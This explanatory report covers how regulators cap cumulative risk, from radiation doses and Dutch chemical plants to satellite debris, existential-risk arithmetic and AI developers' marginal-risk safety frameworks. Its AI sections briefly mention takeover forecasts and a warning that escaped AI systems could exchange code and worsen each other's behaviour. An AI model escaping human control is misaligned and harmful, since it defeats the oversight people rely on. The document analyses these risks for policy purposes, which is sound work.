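Radiation protection handles the same problem with two limits. For one of them, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together. A millisievert is a thousandth of a *sievert*, a unit of radiation dose weighted by likely harm. The limit excludes medical treatment and natural radiation. Natural radiation alone gives the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year.

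The operator of a reactor can't easily know what dose its neighbours get from a nearby hospital or waste store, so the ICRP recommends a lower ceiling for each source, called a *dose constraint*. If the constraint is 0.3 millisieverts a year, someone who lives near three sources gets at most 0.9 from them. A fourth could raise the total to 1.2, so the constraint works only if few people live near that many sources, or if the regulator lowers it where they do. National regulators decide how to divide the limit, and each operator must design its plant to stay within its share.

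Workers' total exposure is easier to measure because a badge can record their dose. The ICRP's limit is 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any year. Someone who receives 50 in the first year has 50 left for the next four. A worker who has reached the five-year limit must do other work until the period ends, however safe the next job would be.

These limits mostly hold in normal operation, and the average monitored worker receives far less than 20 millisieverts a year. They are weaker in an emergency. In March 2011, Japan raised its emergency limit for workers at Fukushima from 100 to 250 millisieverts, and six workers still exceeded the new limit.

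An employer can also satisfy the limit without reducing the total harm. Suppose a repair inside a reactor involves a total exposure of 1,000 millisieverts. Ten workers would receive 100 each, which exceeds the limit, but fifty would receive 20 each, which is allowed. The ICRP assumes that the risk of fatal cancer is proportional to the dose, at roughly 5% per sievert, so the expected number of deaths is about 0.05 either way. Regulators have therefore traditionally also required employers to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. The American government planned to drop this principle in 2026, which would leave a limit on each worker's dose that doesn't restrict the workforce's total.

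NASA limits each astronaut to 600 millisieverts of radiation from spaceflight over a whole career. It chose this figure by estimating the dose that would give a 35-year-old woman an average 3% chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. Since 2022, the same limit has applied to men and women of all ages. Earlier limits varied with age and sex, and allowed women and younger astronauts less time in space.

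If each six-month stay on the space station gives an astronaut 80 millisieverts of radiation, a limit of 80 per mission would allow eight stays. NASA's career limit would allow only seven, because an eighth would raise the total from 560 to 640. NASA would have to send someone else, although the eighth stay is no more dangerous than the first.

A round trip to Mars would probably expose the crew to about 1,000 millisieverts, so even a first-time astronaut would exceed the career radiation limit. NASA could fly faster, improve the shielding or grant a waiver. In 2021 the National Academies advised it to decide in advance how it would handle waivers. NASA has a conflict of interest because it both enforces the limit and wants to fly the mission.

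### Dividing a national limit among factories

A person's radiation dose builds up in small amounts that a badge can record. Regulators who cap the risk of chemical accidents have to use estimated probabilities instead, because a plant may release nothing for fifty years and then have a single accident that kills a hundred people.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Dutch engineers developed a method that starts from a risk limit for the whole country. *A framework for risk evaluation* (Houben, Vrijling and van Hengel, 1995) applied it to both natural hazards and technology. The TU Delft textbook *Safety Standards* describes separate limits on individual and societal risk.

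The national limit covers the number of people, N, that one kind of activity kills across the country in a year:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ β × 100

E(N) is the expected number of deaths, and σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies around that average. It is larger when deaths come in rare disasters than when they occur steadily. The factor k, usually 3, sets how much extra weight disasters get, and β reflects how freely people take the risk and what they gain from it. *Flood risk evaluation*, another Dutch teaching text, gives a β of 0.01 for living near a chemical plant. Mountaineering, a risk people choose, has a β thousands of times higher. The 100 is specific to the Netherlands because it depends partly on population size.

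The engineers then divided the national limit among the places where the activity happens. If there are M independent sites, the yearly probability of an accident that kills n or more people at any one of them must be no more than

C/n², where C = [β × 100 / (k × √M)]²

Suppose the country has 100 chemical plants, and the only possible accident at each would kill 100 people. With a β of 0.01, the national limit is 1. C is then [1/(3 × 10)]², or 1/900, and dividing by 100² gives each plant a limit of 1 in 9 million a year. Across all 100 plants, the chance of an accident is about 1 in 90,000 a year.

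An accident that kills 100 people once every 90,000 years on average would almost exactly meet the national criterion. The expected number of deaths is only about 0.001 a year (100/90,000), but the standard deviation is about 0.33, and three times that is 1. Nearly all of the allowed total therefore comes from the standard deviation term, which gives extra weight to disasters. If the government had limited only the expected number of deaths to 1 a year, it could have allowed such an accident every 100 years, which is 900 times as often.

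The formula includes the number of sites, so the total stays fixed as the industry grows. With 400 plants instead of 100, each plant's limit falls to 1 in 36 million and the national risk remains 1 in 90,000. Aviation's limit for each failure condition, by contrast, stays the same however many conditions an aircraft has. But under the Dutch approach, every new plant makes the rules stricter for existing ones. To avoid this, a regulator has to guess how many plants there will eventually be and keep some of the allowance in reserve.

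The sites also have to be independent. If ten plants stand so close together that one explosion would destroy them all, they are effectively a single site where an accident would kill 1,000 people. Under the formula, an accident ten times as large must be 100 times less likely. Dutch flood planners face this problem on a larger scale, since one storm can flood several low-lying areas at once.

The Dutch government set a simpler rule for factories. *What is acceptable risk?* (Wessels and van Hengel, 1993) compares the engineers' approach with that of the environment ministry, which set a fixed limit for each site. An accident that killed 100 or more people could have a probability of at most 1 in 10 million a year. The formula gives the same limit for 1,000 sites and a β of 0.03. But with 2,000 sites at that limit, the national risk would double from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 a year, even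 though every site would still comply with the ministry's rule. The government also treated the limit as guidance, which local authorities could exceed if they gave their reasons.

Dutch policy was stricter about the risk to each person, but that limit wasn't met everywhere either. Since the 1980s, the policy had been that nobody should face more than a one-in-a-million risk of death. *Coping rationally with risks*, a study by the national institute for public health and the environment (RIVM), found that at least 37,000 residents were above the limit because of the storage, use and transport of harmful substances. About 14,000 of them lived near filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas.

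The breach's expected death toll was low. Even if all 37,000 people had faced ten times the permitted risk, it would have been about one death every three years. But the breach was hard to correct because the homes and filling stations were already there, and moving a filling station or the people around it costs much more than refusing permission for a new one.

### Ten thousand satellites a year

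Companies that operate thousands of satellites in low orbits bring them down when they wear out, so that they don't endanger other satellites. Most of a satellite burns up, but some pieces may reach the ground. Since 2001, US government guidelines have called for each object to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing or injuring someone.

That was a cautious limit when satellites were few. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, projected that about 10,000 satellites a year would come down once companies had built the large constellations they were planning. If each satellite posed exactly the maximum allowed risk, there would be one casualty a year on average and about a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.

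The report's own projection was somewhat lower. It assumed that companies would complete 12 proposed constellations by 2035 and that debris from Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites, would survive re-entry. About 28,000 hazardous fragments would then reach the ground each year, and the expected number of casualties would rise from 0.07 a year in 2021 to 0.6, which the FAA describes as one person every two years. An expected 0.61 casualties a year means about a 46% chance of at least one, and some casualties would survive, so the report overstates the risk when it elsewhere treats the same figure as a 61% chance of a death each year.

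Spread over 8 billion people, 0.6 casualties a year would give each person an annual risk of less than 1 in 10 billion. The FAA argues that individual risk is the better measure because casualties from falling debris are so rare. But a limit on individual risk would hardly restrict satellites, since even a thousand casualties a year would put the average person's annual risk at about 1 in 8 million.

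SpaceX rejected the projection in an October 2023 letter, calling the claims about Starlink "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate" and insisting that its satellites burn up completely, ABC17 News reported. Its main technical objection, according to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public at Risk from Starlink Debris*, was that the Aerospace Corporation, the non-profit that did the analysis for the FAA, had relied on a 23-year-old NASA study of Iridium satellites, which weren't designed to burn up completely.

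The total depends heavily on this objection, because Aerospace assumed that each Starlink satellite could leave three dangerous fragments, and Starlink accounted for over 85% of the projected risk. Without Starlink, the expected number of casualties in 2035 would be about 0.09 a year, not much higher than in 2021. The FAA acknowledged this and recommended settling whether any debris survives. SpaceX has since confirmed that a 2.5-kilogram piece of a Starlink satellite landed on a farm in Canada in 2024. This shows that the satellites don't always burn up completely, but not how often debris survives a normal disposal, because the piece came from a failed launch that left the satellites in an unusually low orbit.

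In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, asked for comments on casualty risk, including whether to count the total for a whole constellation. According to the FAA, companies with large constellations generally wanted the FCC to keep judging each satellite separately, while those without them preferred a total. The government had already said in its 2019 guidelines that operators of large constellations should limit their cumulative risk, but it gave no number.

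A regulator that capped the total risk would also have to decide how to divide it among companies. If the FCC allowed 0.1 expected casualties a year, that would cover 1,000 re-entries at the existing limit of 1 in 10,000 each. If it took applications in order, the first big company could use up the whole allowance. If it split the allowance equally among four companies, each would get 250 re-entries, whether it operated 50 satellites or 5,000. The FAA raises both possibilities, and also asks whether regulators should count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it comes down, which they may not be able to predict. An allowance would still reward safer designs. It would cover 10,000 re-entries by satellites with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each, and steering them into an empty part of the ocean could allow more.

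No American agency could apply such a budget to the whole world. The FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from other countries. The FCC can set conditions for foreign satellites whose operators want to serve American customers. Neither agency could control a foreign constellation that was launched from another country and didn't serve American customers, even though its debris could land in the United States.

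The FCC still has no cap on the total casualty risk from many satellites. In July 2026 it replaced its satellite licensing rules with a new system, described in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026). It kept the existing figure for casualty risk and adopted a "default to yes" approach, under which it presumes that an application that complies with the rules is in the public interest. NASA had suggested that satellites in large constellations should use their engines to leave orbit. The FCC replied that special requirements would be premature because neither agency had defined a large constellation. Its further questions about orbital debris concern tracking and collisions, not the risk to people on the ground.

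The new rules do require operators of satellites in these orbits to report on their re-entries twice a year. These reports could help someone estimate the total, but they don't limit it.

### Refusing the next applicant

The caps that work best have three things in common, and the satellite rules lack all of them.

| System | What it adds up | Who divides it | When it is used up | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
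| Pesticides | Doses that do the same kind of harm | EPA | New uses must wait, or old ones must go | Largely, for the harm EPA measured |
| Radiation | One person's yearly dose | National regulators | The worker changes jobs, or the source cuts its emissions | Usually, but not at Fukushima |
| Spaceflight | An astronaut's career dose | NASA | The astronaut stays on the ground, unless NASA grants a waiver | Mars would test it |
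| Dutch factories | Expected deaths, with extra weight for disasters | The formula, by number of sites | Each site must become safer | The government used a fixed line per site instead |
| Satellites | Nothing, since each one has its own limit | Nobody | No total to use up | No cap to test |

First, the authority can measure what it is limiting before anyone gets hurt. Inspectors can test an apple for pesticide, and a badge can record a worker's radiation dose. Nobody can directly measure a 1 in 9 million chance of an explosion, so a regulator must rely on models, whose results can differ widely. For satellites, the projected total changes more than sixfold depending on whether the model assumes Starlink leaves three fragments or none. A measurable quantity can still be the wrong one to limit, as the dispute over chlorpyrifos suggests, but people can at least check whether the total has exceeded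 the limit.

Second, one authority can see and control all the sources that count towards the total. EPA sets the tolerances for every pesticide on food sold in the United States, and NASA keeps a record of each astronaut's dose. This is easier when the total covers one country or one person than when it covers satellite debris, which can fall almost anywhere, whichever government licensed the launch.

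Third, the authority can refuse an applicant whose risk is no greater than those it has already accepted. This can seem unfair, especially to a new company whose pesticide is no worse than its competitors'. EPA can reduce the unfairness by cutting back older uses, though their owners will object. Under the FCC's presumption, by contrast, a satellite that meets the 1 in 10,000 limit has the same claim to a licence no matter how many others come down that year.

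## What do estimates of existential risk imply over decades and centuries?

An *existential risk* is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed 99% of people wouldn't count if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation.

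The best-known estimate is from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. Most of that risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which he put at 1 in 10 and 1 in 30 in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He put all natural causes together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000. These are one person's judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they show only the right order of magnitude.

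### The same risk every century

A risk of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% a year. If every century were that dangerous, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 52% over four centuries and 84% over ten. Humanity would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting another 5,000 years, roughly the length of recorded history. Removing all of this century's risk would lower the ten-century risk only from 84% to 81%.

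Ord thinks we live in an unusually dangerous period, and that existential risk will fall if we get through it.

His figure for natural risks rests on better evidence. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his reasoning that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if natural risks had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century. The chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 540 million. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would be 82%.

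Our survival is biased evidence about natural risk, because nobody would be here to estimate the risk if we had died out. But *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that also uses the record of natural disasters and the typical survival of other mammals. It puts the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to Ord's figure.

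There is no such record for nuclear weapons, let alone for advanced AI. If the total risk has been 0.18% a year since 1945, humanity had about an 86% chance of surviving this long. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is lower.

### Nuclear roulette

In 1959 the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He argued in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* that statesmen might play it a few times without disaster, but that sooner or later neither side would swerve.

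In *Nuclear War*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman made a similar argument using probability. He imagined someone playing Russian roulette every day. A revolver with 600 chambers instead of six would let the player live a hundred times as long on average, but it would still eventually kill him. Hellman compared every small war, stray missile and false alarm to a pull of the trigger, with civilisation at risk. American warning systems produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He concluded that over a century these small chances make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

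That conclusion requires a fairly high yearly risk, about 3% for the chance of war to reach 95% in a century. Hellman later gave a lower minimum. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports his estimate that a child born that year had at least a 10% chance of dying early in a nuclear war. Spread evenly over an 80-year life, that minimum is about 0.13% a year, and at that rate the cumulative risk would take nearly 2,300 years to reach 95%.

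The argument is stronger against anyone who plans to rely on deterrence indefinitely, because any constant yearly risk that deterrence will fail, however small, approaches certainty over a long enough period. In a discussion that Susan D'Agostino introduced for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hellman quoted the former defence secretary James Schlesinger as saying in 2009 that America would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity".

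But the yearly risk needn't stay constant. Hellman thought that halving the number of weapons wouldn't prevent an eventual catastrophe, and that only an end to the "mentality of war" would. Even so, halving the yearly risk would double the average wait for a catastrophe, giving people more time to reduce the risk further.

### How fast must the risk fall?

According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, there is a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rates of all future years add up to a finite total. If the total is H, the chance of survival is e^(−H), which is zero when H is infinite. The total can be infinite even if the risk keeps falling.

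Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century, 1 in 7 in the next, then 1 in 8, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is

5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × … × (n + 4)/(n + 5) = 5/(n + 5)

The risk is 5% after 95 centuries and 0.5% after 995. It shrinks towards zero, but so does the chance of survival, which roughly halves each time the period doubles.

Squaring every risk after the first gives the series 1/6, 1/49, 1/64, 1/81 and so on. The chance of surviving for ever is then 5/7, or about 71%.

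| Risk in each century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 every time | 16% | 1 in 83 million | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, … | 33% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/49, 1/64, … | 76% | 72% | 71% |

Surviving for a limited time, rather than for ever, still requires a very low risk. To have an even chance of lasting another million years, humanity needs an average existential risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century.

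One way to make a risk fall fast enough is to keep backup copies. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* considers someone who makes copies of themselves in different places, each with an independent chance of dying. The number of copies has to grow only logarithmically with time. For example, if each copy has a 50% chance of being lost in any period and the owner replaces the losses, it is enough to add two copies each time the elapsed time doubles. That comes to about 40 copies after a million periods. The plan fails if a single disaster could reach all the copies.

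### Risks of waiting and risks of moving on

Hellman's argument is about a *state risk*, which builds up over time like the state hazard in Gan's model. AI may be different if most of its danger is a *step risk*, which comes from the advance itself rather than the time it takes.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it. This was a big part of why he thought rapid progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

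If humanity faces the risk from AI only once, it makes no sense to repeat Ord's whole 1 in 6 every century. Without his 10% for AI, the other risks come to about 7.4% per century, if they are independent of it. Counting the AI risk once and the other risks in each of ten centuries gives a total of 58%, compared with 84% if everything repeats. The true total could be higher than 58%, because AI systems can also do harm for as long as people use them.

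### Can faster growth lower the total?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technology can make humanity safer in the long run. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.1% risk each year. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk is about 4.9%.

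Stopping technological development doesn't help in this model, because existing technologies continue to pose a risk. In an accompanying thought experiment, a shock returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

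The simple model doesn't explain why later technology should be safer. If it isn't, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows, though faster growth may bring it sooner. The second model therefore adds a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the government spends more on safety. The risk rises at first and then falls. Economists call this shape a *Kuznets curve*, and some have proposed the same pattern for pollution.

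Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the yearly risk eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is as slow as the decline in the middle row of the table, and catastrophe is still certain in the end. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the risk falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

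One simulation starts from an assumed existential risk of 0.1% a year today. The yearly risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Even this small gain depends on everything speeding up together. In the paper's own counterexample, safety measures improve at a fixed pace and cut the danger in proportion to t². If technology raises the danger in proportion to t^0.5, the yearly risk falls as 1/t^1.5, which is fast enough for survival to be possible. If faster technology raises it in proportion to t^1.5, the risk falls only as 1/t^0.5, and survival becomes impossible. So the model does little to justify a company speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace.

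It also gives no general answer for step risks. If each new technology carries the same risk however fast it arrives, and the government doesn't respond, growth doesn't change the total risk. The abstract of the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) still concludes that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high.

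### Why expect the risk to fall?

Thorstad thinks the case for a short time of perils is weak. People who worry about existential risk usually attribute it to powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should grow.

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect that risk will fall. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as rival nations. Thorstad replies that the largest countries already contain over 15% of the world's people, and several others at least 5%. Uniting them would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to whoever was in charge, and he thinks risk would need to fall by a far larger factor.

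Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord worries most about AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence able to control the whole Earth.

He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments, but objects that Aschenbrenner attributed the risk to consumption in an earlier version, whereas the danger from AI and biotechnology comes from advances in the technology itself. The 2024 paper fixes this by making the risk depend directly on technology. He also objects that governments may spend too little on safety because each country would rather let others pay, and this objection still applies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

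The benefit of reducing risk this century depends on how long the risk stays high. If it stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds a tenth of a century to that expectation. If the risk drops to 0.1% per century after two centuries, the same cut adds about 16 centuries. But if the drop comes only after 50 centuries, the cut again adds only about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

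Thorstad's objections mean that we can't calculate the total risk over the next thousand years from a high estimate for this century without also assuming something about what happens afterwards. They don't show that the risk will stay high, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting one capable decision-maker in charge.

### What forecasters expect from AI

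Most current forecasts of AI risk cover decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two sets of forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. One comes from LEAP, the institute's expert panel, which answered in May and June 2026. The other comes from AIRO, a dashboard, and gives the median forecasts of four leading AI models on 10 September.

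These forecasts give the cumulative risk by several dates, so we can calculate the risk between them. AIRO gives 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, the risk over the next 20 years is 1 − 0.94/0.9953, or about 5.6%, which averages 0.29% a year.

| Period | LEAP total by the end | LEAP risk per year | AIRO total by the end | AIRO risk per year |
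|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 0.3% | 0.07% | 0.47% | 0.11% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 2% | 0.09% | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 5% | 0.06% | 12.3% | 0.14% |

The experts' yearly risk is nearly flat. AIRO's is 0.01% for the first 12 months, rises, and then halves after 2050. This looks like a Kuznets curve, but a forecaster unsure whether AI was dangerous would also lower the yearly risk after decades without a catastrophe.

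AIRO's 0.01% for the next year is too low to extrapolate to later decades, because compounding it would give about 0.24% by the end of 2050, 25 times less than AIRO's own figure. The yearly averages are also rough, because the median forecaster for 2030 may not be the median forecaster for 2050.

The four models' forecasts are also not independent, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and the forecasting errors of such models tend to overlap. Their forecasts for 2050 still range widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

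Some leading AI researchers give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. The other forecasts cover any catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, which includes extinction, so his estimate also implies a risk above 10% by their broader measure. If the risks after 2030 are spread evenly, AIRO implies about 2% by September 2036 and the experts about 0.8%. Hubinger's 10% minimum is about five times the first figure and twelve times the second.

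The Forecasting Research Institute describes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. At an Axios event in 2025, he said things could go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. A 25% chance would mean about 1.4% a year over 20 years, or about 1% a year over 30 years, but these annual figures don't mean much because the estimate lacks a definite outcome or date.

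Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. His remark can't go in the same table because it included no number and a takeover might not kill anyone. It would also be wrong to convert it to a yearly rate and extend that to 2100 if he thinks the danger lies mainly in the next few years.

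### How much extinction risk is too much?

Bertrand Russell wrote in his autobiography that even a small probability of human extermination should deter us from any policy that allows it, but he didn't say how small. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every policy, since few can reduce the chance to exactly zero.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs the risk of extinction against the wealth that AI could bring. If each doubling of consumption adds less wellbeing than the last, the planner will tolerate very little risk, however fast the economy grows. The same condition makes long-term survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and they consider it realistic. Someone who relies on this condition to be optimistic about the future can't consistently accept a large risk in exchange for faster growth.

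Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different conclusion, partly because he considers only the interests of people who already exist and not those of future generations. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

A cap on existential risk set at the natural level would be about one in a million a year, using Ord's estimate. The AI Futures Project's example cap is 1% per company per month. Within about seven hours, the cumulative risk from one company at that cap would exceed Ord's estimate of natural risk for a century. Within 11 months, it would exceed the 10% he estimates for AI over a century.

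## How do AI developers judge the risk of the next release?

GovAI found that AI companies increasingly ask how much releasing a model would add to the existing risk of catastrophe. The answer depends on the baseline they use. A company could instead try to estimate the chance that the model causes a catastrophe.

Suppose a company releases a new model every year, and each one replaces the last. The first carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the second 2%, and so on up to 10% for the tenth. The company's rule allows each release to add at most two percentage points to the risk. If the company compares each model with the previous one, all ten pass, because each adds only one point. But if it compares them with a world without AI, every model from the third on fails.

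Under the first test, the total risk over the ten years is about 43%. Under the second, the company has to keep using its second model, and the total is about 17%. The fixed baseline stops the yearly risk from rising but doesn't limit the total.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". In *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), Alaga and Chen distinguish pre-AI baselines from post-AI ones, which include the AI models that people can already use. A post-AI baseline rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model.

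A baseline can also stay fixed at a date when some AI already existed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Its test is whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need. "Otherwise" can mean in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so being only slightly more dangerous than a 2026 model doesn't count in favor of a model released in 2027.

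### When the baseline is a competitor

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, describing the dangers each one tests for and the safeguards it requires. GovAI found that at least six of the frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Its framework in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
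| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Could reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including AI models that anyone can download |
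| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other AI models |

Under the conditions OpenAI attached, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak by itself. If the other developer's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 51% and still meet it.

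Meta's test has a different problem, which arises if two companies release equally capable models and a terrorist could build a weapon with either. Removing one model wouldn't prevent the attack, because the terrorist could use the other, so neither counts as critical. GovAI says it's unclear how Meta applies its test in practice, but describes a similar problem in law. Suppose a worker has spent time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all five owners liable.

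Judging a release against a competitor's can also push risk up when both companies are trying to be careful. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts one point more risk than the other's latest model, they will go from zero to ten points in ten releases, even though neither is ever more than one point above the other.

### The companies' case

Developers have good reasons to consider what competitors have done. Suppose anyone can download an unprotected model that gives real help with making a biological weapon. Even if another company spent months improving the filters on an equally capable model, terrorists could still use the unprotected one. OpenAI argues in its framework that a less careful developer limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk. Anthropic argued in its framework that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case.

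GovAI suggests that developers also want to avoid the time and expense of safeguards, a motive that none of the frameworks mentions. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A rival that skips such monitoring could use that computing power for a better model.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Researchers can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete part of a dangerous task. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the model has raised the success rate by ten percentage points. Researchers can't observe how often a new model causes a catastrophe, so to work out the absolute risk they would also need to know how many people would attempt the real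 task and what would happen if they succeeded.

Other industries make such comparisons too. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because this rule permits no increase, a long series of new trains, each compared with the last, can't gradually become more dangerous. But GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

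### Would the total really stay the same?

The companies' argument works only if lowering one developer's safeguards leaves the total risk roughly unchanged. For deliberate misuse, GovAI says this requires that criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. All three conditions are doubtful. A would-be terrorist may never have heard of the less protected model, or may lack the hardware to run it. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone.

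The argument is weaker for accidents, because the number of accidents depends on how many people use each model. Suppose a chatbot with poor safeguards gives one user in a million dangerously bad medical advice. If a company with 100 million users copies the poor safeguards of a rival with 10 million, the expected number of people who get such advice rises from 10 to 110.

This argument is even weaker if the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, because each poorly protected model adds its own chance of escape. GovAI warns that several escaped systems might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

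A developer would also need to know how dangerous its competitor's model is and how well the competitor protects it. Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret, which makes their models look less protected than they are. A developer that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards will be too willing to lower its own safeguards. The next company may then take those lowered safeguards as its baseline.

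### Smaller steps

David Krueger thinks judging releases by their marginal risk is an excuse for building dangerous systems. His strongest practical objection is that a company can reduce the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps. If a new model would add three points of risk and the limit is two per release, the company can release two intermediate versions first. Every release then stays within the limit, but the company reaches the same level of risk, perhaps on the same day.

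This works only if the baseline moves. Compared with a world without AI, the final model adds three points no matter how many versions came before it. Another solution would be to limit how fast a company may add risk, but Krueger hadn't seen anyone propose that.

Krueger also argues that people wouldn't accept this reasoning in other fields. He imagines a laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, whose staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless. That doesn't make the first laboratory acceptable, but a correct calculation of marginal risk doesn't excuse it either. One laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two together have about a 21% chance, so closing either would lower the risk by about ten percentage points. Marginal risk is much smaller than absolute risk only when the disaster would probably happen anyway, as in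 the earlier three-developer example.

Even then, Krueger thinks "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for endangering everyone's lives. He adds that developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and that a policy that normalizes this excuse makes such an agreement harder to reach.

One commenter replied that nobody justifies building advanced AI this way, and that people do it because they think their own involvement improves the chance of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an official concept, not anyone's personal reasons. But the commenter's defence is also a claim about marginal risk, since it implies the world would be in more danger if these people stayed out. Supporting it requires evidence about what their competitors would do without them.

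In reply to the three-developer example, Krueger noted that if one project had an 80% chance of killing everyone, its own developers would have a strong reason not to start it. The problem would then be trust, since each developer would hold back if it were sure the others would too. This is easier to solve than a situation where each developer gains by going ahead whatever the others do.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment

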